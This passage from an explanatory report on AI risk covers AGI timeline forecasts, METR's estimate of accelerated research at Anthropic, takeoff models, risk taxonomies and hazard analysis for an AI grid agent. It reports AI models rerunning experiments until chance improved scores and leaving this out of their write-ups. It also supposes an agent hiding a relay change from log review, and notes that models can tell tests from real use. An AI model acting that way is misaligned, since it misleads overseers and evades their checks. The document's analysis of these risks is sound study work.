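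The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, shows how fast a careful forecast can change. In late 2025, its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

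The large change came less than three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

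They support this with several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Several of these methods depend on data from or about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The staff reports may also be unreliable. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may still be just as bad at judging their effect.

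A model that assigned a 4% probability to something that happened within three months probably had too narrow a range of outcomes. Lifland and colleagues reasonably moved their dates earlier in response, but an analyst should also allow for another surprise, possibly toward slower progress.

### RAND's framework for planning without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to plan without first settling when AGI will arrive. They separate investments that are useful on any plausible timeline from measures that make sense only on a particular one. For a government, the robust investments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities, and forums for international coordination. The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on AGI coming soon, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it not coming soon. Sarma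 and colleagues ask decision-makers to state their timeline assumptions openly and revisit them.

*January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), which records a meeting of US lawmakers and security experts held by the Federation of American Scientists, offers some support for this. Participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous systems could threaten security and stability, even though timelines are uncertain and the meaning of "AGI" is contested.

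The argument for giving short timelines extra weight is that preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, but if it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early will only have acquired testing laboratories and skilled staff sooner than it needed them.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against precaution. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers and get in the way of defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument that too little caution does more harm than too much can also be used to defend almost any precaution, because it requires only a small chance of catastrophe.

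Robust investments avoid part of this dispute, but they don't help with the hardest decisions, such as whether to delay a powerful model. They also take time to put in place. An international forum that takes eight years to set up is useful unless AGI arrives first. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. An analyst should therefore ask whether each "robust" measure would be finished in time to help, as well as whether it would help at all.

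Their framework also ties each area of policy to a different kind of evidence:

- **Security and safety** policy should follow what AI systems can do, so governments need access to models before release. They should also assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- **Research and competitiveness** policy should continue steadily whatever the timeline, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
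- **Labour** policy can wait for observed economic effects, but governments have to build the machinery for it in advance, since better unemployment insurance and retraining take years to legislate and organise.

The grid company can divide its own decisions in much the same way. Its defences against intruders should depend on what the strongest models anywhere can do, whether or not the company has bought one. Its staffing plans can depend on what it observes in the control room, as long as it keeps the people who could train replacements.

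Different expectations about AI lead to different strategies, which Sarma and colleagues summarise for four types of expert:

| Position | Expectation | Timeline | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current methods are enough, and AI speeds up AI research | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent safety investment; prepare for rapid change in society |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues but needs some new ideas; takeoff is gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
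| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning reaches basic limits | 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI, avoid the costs of overpreparing, fund varied approaches |
| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, but its economic effects are slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Separate capability from impact; let labour policy react to events |

The economic sceptic can agree with the scaling maximalist about everything that happens inside an AI company. They would then favour the same security policy but opposite labour policies. Averaging their forecast dates would be useless to both, which is a good reason to group experts by their assumptions.

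Events can show which position is gaining support. Sarma and colleagues recommend indicators such as the share of AI research done by AI systems, but they are cautious about treating these as trip wires for an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance when AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues do want triggers for *reassessment*, such as an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or one that automates more than half of AI research.

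This distinction makes sense when there is time for a reassessment. If capabilities improve greatly within a few months, the review may finish after the danger has arrived. The grid company could make one exception and agree in advance to suspend the agent's authority to adjust generators on its own as soon as a specified warning sign appears. The company can restore that authority the next day, so a false alarm does little harm.

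### Takeoff speed and the growth model

How much time people will have after AGI arrives depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI improves once it matches people at key cognitive tasks. The arrival date is little help in estimating that time.

Sarma and colleagues compare two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Takeoff is slow if this takes decades or more, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it by economic growth. In a slow takeoff by his definition, economic output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition while the economy barely changes, if the new systems stay inside a laboratory.

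Much of the disagreement concerns what happens when AI does AI research. A simple growth model makes the question more precise. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *c* the available computing power, which stays fixed, and suppose that AI does all the research. Better software gets more research out of the same machines, so the total research effort is *cA*. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *θ*(*cA*)^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

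Here *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way. *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall speed. Collecting the powers of *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *θc*^*λ* *A*^*γ*, with *γ* = *λ* − *β* + 1

Dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. If the ratio is 1, growth is steady and exponential. If it is less than 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the extra researchers can make up for, and growth slows.

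For example, if *β* is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months, the tenth takes about three and a half months when *λ* is 1.2 and almost three years when *λ* is 0.83. In the accelerating case, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. This is impossible in reality, so something the model leaves out must slow its growth before then.

The figure of 0.83 is an estimate of *λ*/*β* for chess software, with a standard error of 0.15. It suggests that automated research on chess programs would slow down by itself, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the data do not exclude acceleration. Chess is also a narrow and heavily studied problem, and there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio for AI research in general.

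Progress can still be fast when the ratio is below 1. If computing power keeps growing, *A* in the model eventually grows at a steady rate, (*λ*/*β*)/(1 − *λ*/*β*) times as fast as compute. With the chess estimate of 0.83, *A* grows 4.9 times as fast as compute, but it would grow only 0.83 times as fast without the feedback from better software to more research. So even on this estimate, full automation would make software progress about six times faster for a given growth in compute.

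Sarma and colleagues describe three positions on takeoff, which differ mainly in the effect they predict from this feedback. People who expect a *gradual* takeoff think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. People who expect a *rapid* one think a company could compress years of progress into weeks or months before outsiders notice. On the *persistent bottleneck* view, a decade or more could separate fully automated research from superintelligence, because progress also needs hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. The growth model leaves out such bottlenecks, so it allows research effort to rise with software alone, even if every important experiment has to wait for the same chips.

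### METR's estimate and Epoch's test

Until recently there was little direct evidence about this feedback because AI companies kept the relevant data private. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

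The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

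Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as development being twice as fast as a year ago. That summary leaves out that the result applied only to well-specified tasks and had a wide range.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate still deserves considerable weight, because METR took no payment and was free to state its main conclusions.

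Cotra, whose 2020 model appears in the table of forecasts, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That condition is the same as *λ*/*β* being greater than 1, and one doubling of the pace cannot establish it. AI has recently gone from doing little of the research to doing a large share, which alone would raise the pace once, whatever the ratio. To test whether the acceleration compounds, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising after most of the work is automated, and separate that rise from the effect of extra computing power.

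The evidence counts against one form of the bottleneck view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's conclusion that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A bottleneck could still appear later, when AI has taken over the easier parts of the work.

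*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on one of the harder parts of AI R&D, in which AI agents had to invent a new way to improve a trained language model. The experiment compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent human paper in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither Anthropic's Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to produce ideas, implement them, analyse the results and try again.

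Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, and counting only the parts that followed the rules, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data did better but still fell short of the original result, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

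The experiment and METR's estimate are compatible. A laboratory can double its pace if people choose the questions while AI writes the code, runs the experiments and pursues clearly defined targets. Epoch's experiment required AI to do the whole process without people. It used one human paper, and the models it tested first are no longer the newest. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. I treat the result as evidence against full automation in the autumn of 2026, but as weak evidence about late 2027.

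The misleading write-ups matter more for the order of analysis because, under Google DeepMind's strategy and several others, AI would take over much of the safety research if progress accelerates. If AI systems exaggerate their results, somebody has to check them, and the lead time for safeguards doesn't shrink as quickly as that for new capabilities. Checking automated research should therefore come before any plan that depends on that research.

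### The case for slow progress or slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI's effects will arrive slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect its consequences to spread over decades, because organisations have to change how they work, regulators have to approve new uses, and someone has to accept liability for failures. We also can't tell from a new capability alone whether attackers will gain an advantage over defenders, since real attacks face practical obstacles. They favour making society more resilient to a range of harms over drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

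Some current evidence supports their view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. Two of the models lead Epoch's capabilities index, but none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee, which suggests that scoring well on benchmarks is still quite different from doing useful work.

The argument for slow adoption is strong for the grid company's own agent, because the company decides which powers to give it and how quickly, and a regulator would probably have to agree. The argument is weaker for attackers, who need no regulator's approval and can use a new model without first reorganising a large company. An analyst who accepts slow adoption can therefore worry somewhat less about accidents with the company's own agent, but not about attackers.

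Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping objection in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, published by Tech Policy Press the day before METR's estimate. They respond to a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. They argue that progress in AI requires improvements in many areas, including network design, hardware, data and training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck. It may also need breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made. They add that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, and they see no evidence that AI systems will find one by themselves. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be minuscule.

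They are right that Chan and colleagues need to show how automation would get past each possible bottleneck, and Epoch's test supports their doubt that coding skill is enough. But their conclusion is much stronger than their argument supports. If nobody knows what AGI requires, the argument supports a wide range of dates, not the claim that AGI is far away. Engineers have often improved AI by methods whose results they could not predict in detail. AI could also cause serious harm before AGI exists.

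Their other point, about scope, is more convincing. They argue that the race to build AGI is itself a danger because it could hasten catastrophic climate change. They expect AI's energy demand to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the additional energy. An analyst who counts only what AGI might do after it arrives will miss this kind of harm. The grid company would see early signs of it in requests to connect new data centres.

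### Which risks move up

If progress is fast, the most urgent risks arise inside AI companies before they release their models. A misaligned model that does much of the research could influence its successors, and thieves could steal a model far ahead of any on the market. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their best researchers, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Google DeepMind had deferred work on the risk that AI speeds up capability research far more than safety research. METR's estimate is new evidence about the capability behind that risk, so under DeepMind's own rule, it should now reconsider the deferral.

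Safeguards that are ready, or nearly ready, come first in this case. For a developer, these include access controls, close monitoring of AI used inside the company, and a decision made in advance about who can stop a training run. The grid company has less influence over events, but it can reduce the agent's permissions in a day and refuse a new version until its engineers have tested it. Safety tests would also go out of date faster, because each applies only to the version tested.

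Gradual progress leaves more time to learn from small failures. Misuse of released models and mistakes in everyday operation would rank higher than under fast progress, since more people would be using the systems while their weaknesses were still being discovered. Structural risks would also rank higher, because AI would be spreading through the economy and there would still be time to agree on rules, such as how the agents of neighbouring grids may deal with each other. Safeguards with long lead times would become worth starting.

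If progress meets a lasting bottleneck, the analyst can spend less time on superintelligence and more on systems like today's. Mistakes, over-reliance, effects on jobs, and energy use would account for more of the expected harm. Retraining people to run the grid without the agent, which ranked second in the worked example at a two-year median, would probably become the company's main project. Cyberattack stays near the top in all three cases because OpenAI has already placed a released model at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

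The hardest case to plan for combines fast progress in the laboratory with slow change everywhere else. Employment figures and the daily running of the power grid would look normal while the most capable systems moved far ahead of anything the public could use. Sarma and colleagues want developers to measure how much of their research is done by AI, in a standard form that they could share with others if coordination became necessary. METR's work at Anthropic is a start toward this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. People outside the company could not have detected such a crossing from its effects on the economy.

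## Finding the risks: lists and classifications

The lead-time calculation in the previous section started from two risks the grid company already knew about. To find others, most analysts begin with a classification, a set of categories someone else drew up, and ask how each kind of harm could arise in their own system. An engineer who reaches the category "overreliance", for example, might remember that the night shift approves the agent's schedule in two minutes, and write down a risk nobody had recorded.

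Some classifications start from a question that applies to every risk, such as who intended the harm, and make each possible answer a category. The categories are tidy, but this method doesn't identify the risks that belong in them. Other classifications group similar risks that people have already described. They cover plenty of risks but leave out any that the original writers overlooked.

### The literature in 2020

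McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, worked from existing descriptions of the risks. On 26 August 2020, about three months after OpenAI described GPT-3, they searched three academic databases for articles that combined terms such as "artificial general intelligence" with words such as "risk" or "safety". The search found 136 records, or 97 without duplicates. They kept 17 articles after screening titles and abstracts, and 11 after reading the full texts. They then added five from the bibliographies of those articles, for a total of 16.

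The review accepted only English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals that dealt with the risks of AI at or above human level. It left out books, preprints and conference papers, although computer scientists routinely publish new work at conferences, as McLean and colleagues acknowledge. The 16 articles are therefore a small and rather unrepresentative part of what people had written about AGI risk by then. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories:

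- AGI that escapes the control of its owners or managers
- AGI with unsafe goals, whether people set them or the AGI develops them
- the development of unsafe AGI, especially in a race to be first
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management, meaning risk procedures and laws that cannot cope with AGI
- existential risks to humanity as a whole

These categories mix causes, properties of the machine and outcomes. If a race to develop AGI produced one with unsafe goals, which then escaped and killed everyone, that scenario would fit at least four of them. No category covers people deliberately misusing an obedient AGI, although the review's introduction mentions malevolent groups.

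Half of the articles were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, two assessed existing standards or laws, and one was a survey. Only three described what the AGI would do. McLean and colleagues consider this a significant limitation, because most formal methods of risk assessment need at least a description of the system's tasks and goals. None of the articles examined military or medical systems.

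Several of the same researchers later wrote *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues), which analyses an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI and identifies five categories of risk. Two of them, sub-optimal performance and enfeeblement (people losing abilities that they hand over to the machine), are not among the review's six. Both are fairly ordinary problems that an analyst is more likely to notice when thinking about a specific machine and crew.

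### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were so many classifications that researchers at MIT began to collect them. For their AI Risk Repository, they extract each risk from its original framework, record the supporting quotation and page number, and label the risk under two shared schemes. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) argues that the fragmentation of earlier work impedes a coordinated response because people cannot easily tell whether two frameworks cover the same thing.

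The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown quickly. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reported over 700 entries soon after the repository's launch in August 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reported more than 1,600, from 65 frameworks. According to McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, nine more frameworks were added on 4 December 2025. The latest count, from March 2026, is 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks.

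Some of the repository's 1,725 entries overlap. It includes McLean and colleagues' six categories, for instance, so an AGI escaping its owners' control is listed alongside other frameworks' versions of loss of control. Most of the growth probably comes from more people publishing lists.

The causal taxonomy, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets it out, asks three questions about each risk:

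- Did a decision or action by an AI cause it, or one by a human?
- Was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal?
- Did it occur before or after deployment?

Each of the three questions has three possible answers, including "other", so there are 27 possible combinations. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

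The 24 subdomains are probably the most useful part for the grid company. A team can go through them in an afternoon, and several apply directly to the control room, including overreliance, lack of robustness, attacks on the AI system and risks from interactions between AI systems. The full database is better for looking up how others have described a risk the team has already noticed.

### The EU Code's list and search process

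Using the MIT repository and signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are both voluntary, but the Code has more force because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter.

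That chapter covers "systemic risk" from the most advanced models. It names four such risks that every signatory must assess, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** making attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
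- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to consider incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and information from regulators. The examples they must draw on include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, so a developer that knows its model will run power grids should at least list blackouts as a candidate.

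Next, they examine the nature and sources of each candidate. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the model. The Code's non-exhaustive list of sources has 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. Finally, the signatory decides which candidates qualify and writes scenarios for these and for the four named risks.

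A flaw in an AI agent that burns out one power line would almost certainly not qualify as a systemic risk. The same flaw might qualify if fifty grid companies used the agent, though a developer could still argue that much simpler software would have made the same mistake. The developer therefore has to search broadly at first but has plenty of room to discard risks afterwards.

For the four named risks, a signatory has to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, but for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* records that the second draft of the Code named a fifth risk, large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final version, discrimination appears only among the examples to consider and the possible sources of risk. The experts who led the drafting wrote that they had to make difficult trade-offs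 and deal with legal constraints, so the list of four can't be taken as a purely scientific finding about which dangers are greatest.

### Six grid failures under four schemes

The EU's list of named risks classifies them mainly by outcome. Google DeepMind's four areas, described earlier, classify risks by who intends harm, and MIT's causal taxonomy classifies them by cause and timing. The EU's list of risk sources is organized by the properties of the system and its surroundings. The table applies each scheme to six things that could go wrong with the grid agent. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

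| Failure | Outcome (EU named risks) | Intent (DeepMind) | Cause and timing (MIT) | System properties (EU sources) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maintenance record is missing and the agent overloads the line | None | Mistake | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Access to critical infrastructure |
| An intruder posing as an engineer orders the overload | Cyber offence, arguably | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | Weak infrastructure security |
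| The agent changes a relay setting and hides it from the log review | Loss of control | Misalignment | AI, intentional, after deployment | Ability to evade oversight; misalignment |
| After ten years, nobody can run the grid without the agent | Loss of control, by the wording | Structural | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Level of human oversight |
| The agents of neighbouring grids jointly overload a line | None | Structural | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Poor coordination with other AI systems |
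| The developer orders the agent to black out a city | Cyber offence, arguably | None | Human, intentional, after deployment | Access to critical infrastructure; malicious actors |

The EU's four named risks don't cover the missing record or the neighbouring agents, which may well be the failures that control room staff see most often. DeepMind's risk areas don't cover the hostile developer, for the reason given earlier. The EU scheme has a different difficulty with that case, because it relies on the developer, who is the attacker, to assess the risk.

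MIT's causal taxonomy can classify any risk because it includes an "other" option. But it classifies an intruder and a hostile developer the same way, although identity checks would stop only the intruder. Timing can also be hard to classify. If training taught an agent to ignore maintenance warnings, the cause came before deployment and the harm after it. A taxonomy can therefore have a place for every risk and still do little to help an analyst think of risks or choose safeguards.

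Double counting is more of a problem in MIT's domain taxonomy. The intruder fits both "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" and the subdomain that covers cyberattacks by malicious actors. The hidden relay change fits the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals and the one for dangerous capabilities, which includes deception. This overlap is harmless while the team is looking for risks, and may even help, because people get two chances to notice the same risk. But if somebody later adds up the probabilities by category, they will count some events twice. The company should list each event once in its register, with as many labels as it likes.

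### Loss of control as one subject or three

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by over 100 independent experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. It describes these categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The report uses "systemic" for risks that come from widespread deployment across society, so it classifies a large cyberattack as malicious use, although the attack would be a systemic risk under the EU's definition.

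The International AI Safety Report places loss of control under malfunctions and gives it its own section. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) also has a separate heading for assessing it. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This might happen because someone designs or instructs a system to undermine human control, or because the system is misaligned. Control can also be lost passively, through over-reliance on AI, which resembles the gradual disempowerment described earlier. The report mentions this passive form in a footnote and leaves it partly to the section on human autonomy.

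Under DeepMind's division by intent, these would be three separate problems: misuse, misalignment and a structural risk. Each division is useful for a different job. Preventing loss of control requires separating the causes, because checking users' identities does nothing about a misaligned model, and training the model better does nothing about operators who have forgotten how to run the grid. The cause matters much less for recovery. In all three cases the company needs a way to switch the agent off, older software that still works and people who can use it. If three teams each handled one cause, each might assume that another was maintaining the fallback.

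The EU's definition makes the passive form easy to overlook in another way. A company that can no longer run its grid without the agent has, in practice, lost the ability to shut the agent down, so this situation fits the opening words of the definition. But nearly all the possible causes listed after them are things a model does, such as deceiving people or seeking power, and a developer working through the list could easily conclude that the risk was absent.

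The report also offers a way to look for loss of control through the system's properties, by checking whether the AI has sufficient capabilities, whether it tends to use them harmfully, and whether its surroundings give it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are (energy grids are one of the report's examples), what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. This breakdown is practical for the grid company, which cannot see into the model or retrain it but can quickly remove its access to staff email or the relay settings.

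### Unknown risks and open-ended testing

Analysts can use a good list to check that they have not overlooked risks other people already knew about, but even a long list cannot show that no other risks exist. If new frameworks stopped requiring new categories, that would be a better sign of completeness than the number of entries. It would still be weak evidence, because the people who write frameworks read one another's work and may overlook the same risks.

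Incident records are more independent of that literature, but they contain only what has already happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for each group of risks separately from the severity of those risks. It found that catastrophic risks could have severe consequences but that real-world exposure to them is limited, and that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. Structural risks do limited harm now and accumulate over time. If the grid company compiled a list from incident reports alone, it would probably leave out much of both groups.

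*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes separate procedures for known and unknown risks. Developers would take known risks from sources such as the MIT repository. They could exclude a risk only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they would have to document the reason. This is much stricter than DeepMind's approach, which excludes structural risks without calling them negligible. Applying the test to each of the repository's 1,725 overlapping entries would be laborious, so a sensible developer would apply it by subdomain.

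To find unknown risks, Campos and colleagues rely on open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack or explore the system without a fixed list of harms. In their biological weapons example, an analyst might overlook that a model able to read very long documents could pick up the relevant biology while in use, even if it didn't learn it in training. Testers who discovered this would have found a new route to a known harm, and the developer would have to redo its risk assessment. The grid agent has a similar weakness, since it reads staff email and could learn from an attachment how to get around a protection its developer assumed it knew nothing about.

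The EU Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's capabilities, but it makes this testing part of the analysis of each risk the developer has already identified. Campos and colleagues make it part of identification, which seems better because an unexpected finding may be unrelated to the risk being analysed. Under the Code, such a finding should still enter the next round of identification as information about the model, if someone passes it on.

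A test that finds no failures provides limited reassurance. Suppose the grid company runs the agent through 3,000 simulated decisions, picked at random from realistic conditions, and sees no new kind of failure. If such failures occurred independently in 1 out of 1,000 decisions, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. An agent that adjusts generators every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so even after a clean test, an unknown kind of failure could still occur about every three or four days.

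Because red teamers search for problems rather than picking situations at random, they should find more of them, but the calculation no longer applies to their results. The agent may also behave differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Some risks also develop too slowly for any test of this kind. A red team that spent two weeks in a replica of the control room might find a way past the software filter, but it would not be there long enough to see the operators retire, so the company is better off using the list for that risk.

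## Hazard analysis borrowed from safety engineering

After listing its risks, the grid company has to work out how each could happen and which safeguard would stop it. This is hazard analysis, which engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have practised for decades. They developed their older methods for machines whose parts fail in known ways. AI agents don't fit that description, and researchers disagree about which methods still work for systems that contain them.

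### Koessler and Schuett's review

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for methods that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and similar companies could borrow. They started from an international standard and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100 candidates. They selected ten after dropping methods that covered only business risks or neglected rare disasters, along with most of those designed for routine human tasks or hardware reliability.

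| Strength of recommendation | Methods |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Classifications of risks; the Delphi technique (repeated rounds of anonymous expert forecasts); risk matrices (likelihood plotted against severity) |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis; fishbone diagrams (the causes of one event, sorted by type); causal maps; bow tie analysis (the causes of an event on one side, its consequences on the other, with safeguards in between) |
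| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis (forecasts of how events change one another's likelihood); system-theoretic process analysis (STPA); checklists |

The table omits fault trees and failure mode analysis, two of the best-known engineering methods. Koessler and Schuett considered them too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve economic and political interactions as well as broken parts. They advised companies to reconsider such methods if AI became part of critical infrastructure, or if one AI system had to keep another in check. The grid company's agent already meets the first condition, and would meet the second if the company added an AI checker. So the company should probably use both methods, though a developer worried about human extinction might not.

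Few developers have publicly adopted formal hazard analysis since then. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the companies' safety frameworks mention only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, with no systematic way of identifying hazards. The companies may use methods they don't publish. The EU Code also calls for risk modelling, yet *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) described the practice as still at a very early stage. Published scenarios tend to cover a single subject, such as cyberattacks, and usually skip some of the steps between hazard and harm.

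### A fault tree for a blackout

To build a fault tree, an analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works backwards to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means all of them have to happen. The method comes from the nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop. Analysts use it to find minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event, and to estimate that event's probability.

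Suppose the grid company adds a second AI that checks each of the agent's commands before it takes effect. A very small fault tree for "the agent causes a regional blackout" might have two branches under an OR gate:

- The agent sends an unsafe command AND the checker misses it.
- The agent drafts a wrong relay setting AND an engineer approves it AND a line later overloads.

Each branch is a minimal cut set, because removing any one of its events prevents the blackout by that route.

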